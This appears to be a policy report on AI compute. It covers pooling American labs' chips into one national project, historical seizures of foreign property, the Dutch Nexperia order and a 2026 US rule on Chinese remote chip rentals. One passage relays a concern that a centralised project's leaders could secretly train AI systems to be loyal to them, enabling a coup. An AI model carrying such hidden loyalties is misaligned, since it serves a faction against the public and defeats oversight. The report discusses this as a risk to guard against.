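No lab devotes all its compute to a single training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024. A project that used the whole national fleet for one run would have to stop serving customers and testing ideas for more than three months. Berg and Ho themselves warn that very large runs need preparatory experiments, which take time however many chips a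 project has. The one-year estimate for pooling is therefore a better guide to what a merger would achieve than the two-year headline figure.

Later data suggest that the factor of four or five is about right. According to estimates Epoch AI published in September 2026, the five largest American labs together used 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. The government could get closer to five by also taking chips from cloud customers and from the systems that choose advertisements.

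### What companies have built since

Chip supply has grown faster than Berg and Ho projected. The United States had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, 72% of the world's 20 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times over the year to November 2026. If the American stock grew at that rate, it passed 27 million in about August 2026, about 16 months earlier than projected.

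Part of that difference is because Berg and Ho's projection covered only Nvidia's chips, which make up a little over 60% of total compute by Epoch AI's count. If Nvidia's share of American compute is similar, its chips alone would reach 27 million H100e in early 2027, still most of a year ahead of the projection.

In May 2026 Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year, equal to about 3% of American GDP. An Apollo-sized budget would now add only about a quarter to that. A government could still increase the supply of chips by paying for more factories, but these would take years to build, so in a crisis it would mainly contribute by deciding who uses the existing chips.

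The giant training run looks much further off. By mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI had identified used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a four-hundredth of Berg and Ho's figure of 2 × 10²⁹, though labs now disclose so little that it may have missed larger ones. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. In 100 days, using the faster 8-bit format, the site could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁸ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ would need six or seven sites of that size working in sync, and SpaceX had trouble linking campuses little more than 10 miles apart.

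### Converting compute into months

A gain in compute is easier to judge as time. If a lab's compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it will take *t* years to grow by a factor of *k*, where *g* to the power *t* equals *k*. This gives

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

In *AI 2027*, the merger raises the leading company's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, so *k* is 2.5. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the leader would have reached the same compute without a merger in 0.66 years, or about eight months.

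The result depends on the growth rate:

| Gain from pooling | Growth of 2.6× a year | Growth of 3.3× a year | Growth of 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (*AI 2027*) | 11.5 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 3.5× (five labs, end of 2025) | 16 months | 12.5 months | 11 months |
| 4.5× (middle of Berg and Ho's range) | 19 months | 15 months | 13 months |

The two slower rates are Epoch AI's figures for all AI chips, one measured over the past year and the other since 2022. The fourfold rate is the best one for judging a merger now, because a leading lab would probably have grown at that rate without a merger. The slower rates would apply if the leading labs already had most of the world's compute and could grow only as fast as chip supply.

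A slow handover would reduce the gain. If the government took the rivals' existing chips but not their future deliveries, and those chips stood idle for three months while the leader's own fleet kept growing, they would multiply the leader's compute by about 2.1, which is worth six months. After a six-month handover, the gain would be worth less than five months.

The advantage also shrinks after the merger. A lab that quadruples its compute each year while the world's supply triples is taking a larger share, but a merged project already has its rivals' share and can grow only as fast as the supply. If those two rates continued, a project that started with 2.5 times the compute the lab would have had alone would have 1.9 times as much after a year and almost no advantage after three. Pooling would bring forward a concentration of compute that is already under way. Epoch AI expects Anthropic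 and OpenAI to keep increasing their shares, and warns that this could use up the remaining room for growth within a few years.

### Diminishing returns to research

Having compute eight months early does not put a lab's models eight months ahead. Much of a lab's progress comes from better algorithms, and doubling the chips does not double the rate at which researchers find them. A simple way to describe this is to let research speed rise with compute raised to some power, called the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, twice the compute would give twice the speed. The true value is almost certainly lower, and it makes a large difference:

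| Elasticity | Research speed with 2.5× the compute | Research speed with 4.5× the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| 0.4 | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 0.7 | 1.9× | 2.9× |

A project would do almost 17 months' worth of research in a year at 1.4 times its former speed, and almost 23 months' worth at 1.9 times.

The lowest value in the table comes from *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which fitted a model to five decades of AI research and found an elasticity of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labour. If those values still held, a government that seized the machines without recruiting the rival labs' researchers would gain very little. But for most of those decades AI research used far less compute than it does now, so 0.2 is probably too low for a frontier lab.

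Labs' budgets point to a higher number. In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, the elasticity of each research input equals its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for most of the other two thirds, its elasticity is a little under 0.7. This estimate works best for small changes in compute. A lab that suddenly got two and a half times the chips with the same staff might struggle to use them well, and additional research effort may bring diminishing returns.

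*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute an even larger role. It finds that halving the growth of compute would halve the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. When the model also includes researchers' labour, growth in task length falls by about 45%. These results are weak evidence for a high elasticity, because the main version of the model assumes that compute is the only input to research on algorithms. The paper also models a slowdown lasting years, whereas a merger increases compute all at once.

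The effect also depends on how the project uses the chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best models. In that case, the number they can run depends on the ratio of research compute to the compute for one frontier training run. If a merged project multiplied both by 2.5, it would have a bigger model but could run no more of these experiments. To speed up research, it would have to keep its models the same size or find ways to learn from much smaller tests. The paper also tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

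Grok 4's performance also shows that compute alone is not enough. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Some observers suspected that it lacked algorithmic improvements other labs had made.

An elasticity between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore seems reasonable for now, though nobody has measured it well. It could rise as AI takes over more of the research, because labour would become plentiful and chips for experiments would be the main shortage. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts such a rise, but the group says many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

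A short lead would matter much more if better models sped up work on their successors enough for the lead to grow by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities increased research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since coding agents launched is 9%, and rising. If these estimates are right, a merged project would not yet pull steadily further ahead without more chips, but it might if the merger happened a year or two later.

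### Labs and countries

Pooling most changes the compute ratio between the two countries' leading projects. In the *AI 2027* figures, the merger raises OpenBrain's advantage over China's project from 2:1 to 5:1. The ratio of American to Chinese compute stays at 7:1, because the merger creates no new chips and takes none from China.

The estimates for the end of 2025 show the same effect. A Chinese project with all of China's compute would have had slightly more than OpenAI alone, but only about a third as much as the five American labs together. Without such a project, the leading American lab was already well ahead of any Chinese lab.

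China would also have to connect many smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, so a Chinese project would have even more trouble than an American one training a single very large model.

### What a merger would lose

The calculations so far assume that the merged project uses the rivals' chips as well as the rivals did. But the chips were already running research programmes, and a merger would end some of them. That would save compute if two labs were testing the same idea, but if they were following different approaches, the country might lose the better one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, warns that a central project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less. Forethought thinks these losses could cancel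 some or all of the gain from pooling.

The speed-up from pooling would more than offset a modest loss from bad management. If pooling made the leading project's research 1.4 times as fast but bad management reduced its output by 20%, the research would still be about 1.1 times as fast as before. With a 30% loss, it would be slightly slower than if the government had done nothing.

The effect on investment could last longer. Data centre owners expect years of income from their chips, and they would have less reason to build if they thought the government might take the chips or decide who could rent them. If this fear slowed the growth of American compute from 2.6 times a year to 2 times, while China's growth did not change, the American advantage would fall from 7 to 1 to about 5.4 to 1 within a year. The merged project might still have more compute than any single American lab would have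 had, but the country's lead over China would be shrinking.

Closing the rivals' commercial services would make this worse. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and according to Epoch AI, labs use revenue and investment to get more compute. If the project stopped selling its models, taxpayers would have to replace that money. A government could reduce the damage by guaranteeing rents and promising to return the chips on a fixed date, if owners believed the promise.

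A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend and more money for each, and the government could help protect it. But one successful theft would expose the country's best work, and Forethought expects that a central project would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project might not be easier to guard, since it would still have many buildings and employees.

### Whether one project would be safer

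Supporters of a single project argue that competition makes labs neglect safety. A company that spends three months checking a model may fall behind one that doesn't. If the labs merged, nobody in the United States would overtake the project during those months. A larger lead over China would also give the project time to pause just before AI became more capable than people, when safety research might be most useful. And fewer projects would mean fewer chances of a catastrophic mistake.

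Security is another argument for central control. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. Theft could give China the results of the merger without the chips needed to produce them. Forethought replies that the government could protect several labs, or require them to protect themselves.

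Forethought also doubts that a merger would reduce racing by much. Rules could limit the race between American labs. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look more responsible. China might centralise its own compute in response, leaving the American lead no larger. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop and let China catch up.

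Forethought mainly objects that a single project would concentrate power. It would leave no competing lab with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, and the public would probably have less access to the best models. The project's leaders, or officials who controlled it, could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to them. Forethought thinks this would increase the risk of a coup or a permanent dictatorship. It tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

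Concentration of power seems a stronger objection than the doubts about speed, because a more successful merger would give the project a larger lead to abuse. The safety benefit depends on the project using its lead to slow down. Rules for several labs could achieve part of that benefit while still letting outside experts check the leader's work. But they could not give one lab more compute, so the case for a merger is strongest if a rival is close behind and the leading lab has already found a danger that it needs months to fix.

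Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, but proposes ways to make a government project safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal authority to block the training of new models. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would have to present evidence of safety before each new stage. Forethought questions whether any such checks would hold once a project had enormous power. The board would at least need to have its authority before the project received the chips, while Congress could still refuse to approve the merger.

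The project would also need to decide how often to test its models. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in 2025 the companies tied their tests to increases in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The threshold was a twofold increase for OpenAI, fourfold for Anthropic and sixfold for Google DeepMind. If a merger multiplied the compute behind a model by 2.5, with no change in algorithms, the increase would trigger new tests under OpenAI's rule but not under the other two.

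## Taking foreign-owned property at home, from German patents to Nexperia

To gain compute at China's expense, the United States could take property that Chinese companies own on American soil, whereas a merger of American labs would not take any chips from China. During the First World War, the United States confiscated German patents and licensed them to American companies, and economists have measured how this affected invention in both countries. In a more recent case, the Dutch government put restrictions on Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in 2025.

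### The confiscation of German patents

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act (TWEA) on October 6, 1917, six months after the United States entered World War I. The act defined an enemy broadly, as anyone of any nationality who lived in enemy territory, or anyone outside the United States who did business in enemy territory (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). A Dutch company that traded with Germany could therefore count as an enemy.

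The government's power over patents grew in stages. At first, American firms could use enemy-owned patents only to help the war effort. In March 1918 Congress let an official called the Alien Property Custodian sell enemy property as if he owned it. In November, one week before the armistice, Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents. By February 1919 the custodian, Mitchell Palmer, held property worth over $500 million in more than 27,000 trusts.

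American companies got most of their licences between 1919 and 1922, after the fighting had ended. Palmer wanted the policy to outlast the war. He wrote of "refusing to permit Germany to prosecute a war after the war", meaning a German effort to win back foreign markets. The Chemical Foundation licensed the patents on the government's behalf, at below-market rates, to any American firm that wanted them. American chemical companies had a lot to gain, because German firms had received 70% of the American patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910.

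### The effect on American invention

Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared the fields of chemistry in which American firms received licences with those in which they did not. The patent office divided organic chemistry into 7,248 narrow subclasses, and 336 of these contained at least one of the study's 727 licensed patents. Moser and Voena counted the patents American inventors received in each subclass between 1875 and 1939. Because tariffs and better scientific training affected all the subclasses, the researchers could attribute a difference that appeared after the war to the licences.

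American inventors received about 0.15 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence. The average was 0.62, so this is an increase of nearly 25%, though the study's headline estimate is 20%. Because American firms might have chosen licences in fields that were about to grow anyway, Moser and Voena repeated the analysis using the number of patents that firms could have licensed in each subclass, and got similar results. They also found no effect on French inventors, who could not get the licences.

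The full effect took eight or nine years to appear, mainly because a patent often leaves out the know-how needed to use it. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed. The German company BASF had kept critical details out of its patent application for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, and American firms needed nearly a decade to replicate it. Companies seem to have learned mostly by making the products themselves. At the chemical company Du Pont, the firm's own licences had about four times the effect of licences held by other firms.

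### The effect on German invention

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2015), in *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, found that confiscating German patents encouraged their owners to invent more. Using 79,591 chemical patents issued in Germany, they compared 101 fields in which American firms had licensed German patents with 111 in which they had not. After 1918, German inventors applied for about three more patents a year in each field with licences than the trend in other fields would suggest, an increase of 28% over their earlier filings.

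Some of the new patents were worth little. Among those whose owners paid to renew them for at least five years, the increase was 17%. The rise was strongest in fields with little previous competition, which suggests that German firms were responding to new American rivals. Patenting may already have been growing slightly faster in the licensed fields before 1918, so the licences may not explain the whole increase. But many of the licences covered dyes and explosives, and German firms making these had far too much capacity after the war, which should have made them less keen to invent. Baten and colleagues therefore think 28% is more likely to be too low than too high.

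### What carries over to chips

The Chemical Foundation could license one patent to many firms, and 326 American firms received at least one licence. The German owners lost their exclusive rights in the United States but could still use their inventions at home. But two users cannot both have a chip's full capacity at once, so if the United States took a Chinese company's chips, the company would lose the capacity that the new user gained.

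The new user would also benefit sooner. Anthropic was probably using Colossus 1 within a month of its deal with SpaceX, whereas the chemical patents took most of a decade to have their full effect. But the benefit would fade quickly, because American computing capacity has been growing about 2.6-fold a year. A fixed set of chips that made up 1% of that capacity would make up 0.4% a year later and 0.15% after two years. After nine years, the chips would probably have been scrapped.

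The finding about German inventors is also a poor guide to how a Chinese AI company would respond. Bayer, which had more patents licensed than any other German firm, kept its laboratories and chemists in Germany. An AI company that lost its chips would lose the equipment it needs for research. It might want to compete harder, as the German firms did, but it would have to replace the chips first.

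Trained models are more like patents, because a government could copy a seized model and give it to several labs. The know-how problem would also be smaller, since a model runs without its makers' help, but it would be larger if the new owner wanted to learn how to train the next model. If the Chinese company had already published the model, the United States would gain nothing by seizing a copy.

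### Freezing and vesting under today's law

Presidents also used TWEA in peacetime until 1977, when Congress restricted it to wartime and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies. Under IEEPA, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then block almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest.

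Congress deliberately left out the power to vest foreign property, or take title to it, when it wrote IEEPA. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress that "we need the capacity for more than a freeze". Congress then added a clause that allows vesting when the United States "is engaged in armed hostilities" or has come under attack. In a declared war, the president could also use TWEA's vesting clause, which is still in the United States Code.

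| Power | When it applies | Whose property | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing under IEEPA | Declared national emergency | Anything in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Control over its use and transfer |
| Vesting under IEEPA | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack, within a declared emergency | Foreign people, organisations and countries that the president determines planned, authorised, aided or engaged in the hostilities or attack | Title |
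| Vesting under TWEA | Declared war | Any foreign country or national | Title |

Under the 2001 clause in the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*, title to the property goes to whatever "agency or person" the president designates, on whatever terms the president sets. Since American law generally counts companies as persons, a president could probably transfer a Chinese data centre directly to an American lab, which the older plant-seizure law would not allow. The 2001 clause would still require the lab to use the property "in the interest of and for the benefit of the United States", which might rule out a simple gift.

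The harder legal question would be whether the owner took part in the hostilities. A Chinese military supplier would be an easy case, but a private cloud company would be harder unless the president determined that it had aided the attack, for instance by running computers for the Chinese armed forces. The company could challenge the determination in court, but the government could show the judge classified evidence that the company never saw. TWEA does not require the owner to have taken part in the hostilities, and its wording would let the president take property even from citizens of allied countries.

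### Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026

As of January 2024, Casey and colleagues knew of only one occasion on which a president had used the vesting clause in IEEPA. On March 20, 2003, as the war with Iraq began, President George W. Bush took title to Iraqi government funds in American bank accounts through *Executive Order 13290* (2003). The order excluded diplomatic funds and money that courts had set aside for people with judgments against Iraq. The United States vested about $1.9 billion, and the authority it set up to govern Iraq had spent $1.67 billion of that by March 2004, mainly on salaries, pensions and ministry operations.

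This shows that a president can use the clause quickly, but money in a frozen account is about the easiest thing to take. It belonged to a government at war with the United States, it needed no staff, and nobody else was using it. A Chinese-owned data centre might have American lenders, landlords and customers, and the Constitution would still protect any American owners' shares of it.

In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told his staff to look for legal ways to use frozen Iranian assets to compensate Gulf countries for damage from the war with Iran, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm. RANE points out that the United States has usually frozen foreign assets and rarely seized them. In July, President Trump promised to spend Iranian funds on damage to ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's foreign minister replied that "no one's assets are safe" once governments make confiscation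 normal, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tehran slams Trump’s threat to use frozen Iranian assets for ships*.

These were plans and promises rather than vesting orders. Bessent had to ask for a legal route even though American forces had been fighting Iran that year. The ceasefire may have been part of the reason, because one half of the clause applies only while the United States "is engaged" in hostilities. If a war over Taiwan stopped after a week, a president who had only frozen Chinese property might find it harder to take title to it.

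Rogelberg (2026) reported in August that federal prosecutors were also reviving prize law, an older wartime power that lets a country take and sell enemy vessels, to seize Iranian oil tankers. Prize law would not help a government take a data centre, though it might conceivably apply to a cargo of chips at sea.

### How much Chinese compute there is to take

Chinese companies probably own few AI chips in the United States, though there seems to be no public count. Chinese AI companies seem to rent most of the advanced chips they use abroad, and American chip restrictions would probably have discouraged them from building a large site of their own.

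If Chinese companies owned 100,000 H100e in America, seizing them would give the United States about three days' worth of growth in its compute. The country had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025 and, at 2.6-fold annual growth, was adding nearly 40,000 a day. But 100,000 H100e would equal 5% of the compute China had at home, so a seizure would hurt China far more than it helped the United States. A freeze would do China the same damage.

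The government has even less reason to use vesting when the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents machines from an American cloud company owns a contract and perhaps some data. The president could block the contract under IEEPA even without armed hostilities. The cloud company could then rent the machines to someone else. IEEPA protects it from lawsuits if it obeys in good faith.

Vesting would matter more if the Chinese company owned the machines, because a freeze might leave them idle. Even then, the government might not have to take title, because IEEPA lets the president "direct and compel" the use of foreign property as well as forbid it. That wording could support an order to rent the machines to an American company, though a court might object that the order came too close to the vesting power that Congress withheld in 1977.

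A government might seize the machines too late to get the models, because a Chinese company that expected a freeze could copy its models home in minutes and delete the originals. The company might even have a legal argument for copying them home after the freeze. IEEPA does not let the president block the export of "information or informational materials", a category that includes films, compact disks and news feeds. But the exemption does not cover material under certain national security export controls, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a trained model as information of this kind.

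### The Dutch order of September 2025

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes chips for cars and consumer electronics. It belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. The Act lets ministers give orders to the owners of goods so that the goods stay available in an emergency, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

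The minister feared that technology and production would leave Europe. According to Evertiq (2025), an electronics news site, the order was issued because Nexperia's chief executive had allegedly tried to transfer assets, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. Dutch ministers described this as a threat to European economic security. The Netherlands was not at war, and Nexperia's chips were not in short supply at the time.

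The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. The minister could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or its future in Europe, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Normal production could continue. The state did not take Wingtech's shares, appoint managers or tell the factories what to make, though news reports often called the order a seizure.

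On October 1 the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears disputes about how companies are run, held a closed hearing on Nexperia. It found "well founded reasons to doubt" the company's management, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). The court suspended the chief executive and put the company's shares under independent management. Dutch officials stressed that these measures were separate from the minister's order. This mattered later because the minister could withdraw his own order but not the court's.

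### China's export block and the carmakers

Nexperia also has a plant in Guangdong, China, that assembles and tests chips, the last steps in production after a factory has printed the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. China responded to the Dutch intervention by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Although the Dutch minister could protect the company's patents and European factories, he could not make the Guangdong plant ship chips to Europe.

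The minister had used a law about keeping goods available, but carmakers soon feared that they would run out of Nexperia's parts. These are simple and cheap compared with AI chips, but a manufacturer cannot deliver a car that lacks one, and it needs time to test and approve a substitute. Maakindustrie.nl's *Government intervention at Nexperia leads to concerns over chip shortages* reported the worry soon after the order. By November, the trade publication Automotive Logistics was calling it a supply crisis in *Dutch government suspends order seizing control of Nexperia*.

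Karremans suspended the order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he said Dutch officials had held constructive meetings with the Chinese authorities. He welcomed the steps China had taken to restore supplies and called the suspension "a constructive step". The supply problem was not yet over. Nexperia said only that its wafer supply was secure despite government measures and "internal governance issues" in China (Braun, *State Intervention Paused*), but carmakers could make little use of wafers without a plant to finish them.

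Karremans kept the option of reviving the order, but it was due to last at most a year, until the end of September 2026.

### The fight in two countries' courts

The Enterprise Chamber's measures stayed in force after the minister backed down, and the dispute moved mainly to the courts. In May 2026, Wingtech and a related company announced a claim in Guangdong that they valued at about €1 billion. A Chinese court then froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and the Dutch equipment maker ITEC (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). At the start of November, Nexperia sued Wingtech and its founder, Zhang Xuezheng, for damages in the Netherlands (EconoTimes, *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court*, 2026).

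On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber went further, barring Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and telling it to drop some of its claims in China, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reported. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

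Each side can hurt the other, but neither can run the whole company. The Dutch court can fine Wingtech and keep it away from the headquarters, while Chinese courts can freeze what Nexperia owns in China. By mid-November 2026, Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)), though the dispute may not be the only reason.

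The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny planning to divide it.

### What control of half a company is worth

The Dutch intervention achieved its narrower aim of preventing a transfer of know-how. More than a year later, Wingtech still could not direct Nexperia's headquarters or move its technology out of Europe. But the order failed to secure the supply of chips. The court's measures alone might have stopped the transfer, but China might have blocked exports in response to those too.

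Most of the damage came from the way Nexperia divides its work between countries. European wafers went to Guangdong for finishing, so China could stop much of the output by closing that one stage. If each country had held a complete production line, the Dutch state could have taken control of one and still had chips to sell. A government that plans to take over a foreign-owned company therefore needs to know which steps happen abroad and how long it would take to replace them at home, much more than it needs to know the value of the assets on its own soil.

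A data centre is easier to take than Nexperia in this respect. Its chips, cooling and power supply are all in one place, and it can keep running after its foreign owner loses control. The owner might lock the machines remotely or withdraw its engineers, but American companies run similar sites and could probably get most of the chips working again. Spare parts would be less urgent, because a large site can lose some of its chips and still be useful.

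A company that makes AI chips would be much more like Nexperia. Most of its value lies in future deliveries, and a state that seized its offices, designs and one of its factories could still end up with no finished chips. That would be worse than doing nothing if the country's own labs had been buying chips from the company.

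## The 2026 American rule on compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies own few AI chips in the United States that the US government could freeze or take ownership of, but they rent many in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 could deprive them of most of this rented compute. The rule makes data centre owners choose between their Chinese customers and their supply of American chips, without the government taking over any machines.

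### How Chinese labs came to rent Nvidia chips

Chinese companies cannot easily buy advanced American chips for their own data centres abroad. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send such chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, confirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

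A Chinese company could still rent chips from a Malaysian or Singaporean firm that had bought them legally. BIS had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) described Nvidia chips sitting in Johor, Malaysia, "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

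Leading Chinese developers relied on computing power abroad. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said the Chinese lab Moonshot had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, relays reporting that overseas chips were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3 model.

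The best available estimate is that rented capacity abroad makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) takes these figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and adds that two thirds of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia. These figures are uncertain because data centres rarely disclose their tenants. Garcia Herrero separately estimates that 32% of working data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, but the figure would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese.

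### What prompted the rule

Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. By August 2026, an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026). The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on the subject, by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026).

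On November 12, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of smuggling chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes work that had been under way for some time.

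Chinese companies expected the rule and hurried to book Nvidia capacity, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (The Business Times, 2026). Nvidia was already tightening access by setting its cloud partners a quota of 51% non-Chinese business, Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026).

### What needs a licence

Under the rule's main requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong. The rule treats companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau and other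 countries under an American arms embargo the same way.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

This threshold is very low. OpenAI used more than 2,000 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Renting 750 H100s for a year would cost about $17 million at $2.60 per H100e-hour. Sites that share work as one system count together toward the threshold, even if they are in separate buildings.

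The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because officials think chips are more likely to be diverted from these countries. An earlier plan also included Norway and South Africa, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports.

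The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A Chinese company could therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for its users, but the rule would apply if it used the chips to train a chatbot. Because of this exemption, Chinese companies mainly lose access to the compute that matters most to the AI race.

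A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the threshold can keep doing so without a licence until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19. If it continues past that date without one, it will "face future export restrictions".

A licence requirement also lets BIS approve some applications. When BIS agreed in January 2026 to consider some chip sales to China, one condition was that buyers screen their remote users (Federal Register, 2026). BIS could attach similar conditions to licences for overseas data centres. How much compute China loses will depend heavily on how many licences Washington grants.

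### How American law reaches a data centre in Malaysia

As with the earlier chip restrictions, American export law applies to chips abroad under the foreign direct product rule. BIS therefore restricted the use of the chips that provide a Malaysian company's computing service, without having to claim power over the service itself.

The rule also covers changes in how chips are used after delivery. If an owner bought chips for local banks and later rented them to a Chinese lab, the change could require a licence, even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small amount of American content, but this rule does not.

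The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about past deployments contestable. An owner who rented out chips while BIS held that renting them out was not an export would have a decent argument against being punished for it, but that argument would not help the owner buy more chips.

American officials cannot directly cut off a tenant in a Johor data centre, so enforcement depends mostly on the threat to future chip supply. An operator that defied the rule would have trouble replacing its chips when they became outdated in a couple of years. Washington can also put pressure on the host country, and the Commerce Department has mentioned import restrictions and new licence rules for countries that tolerate evasion.

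Malaysia quickly told 117 approved data centre projects to comply with the rule, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports. The country has a lot to protect. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

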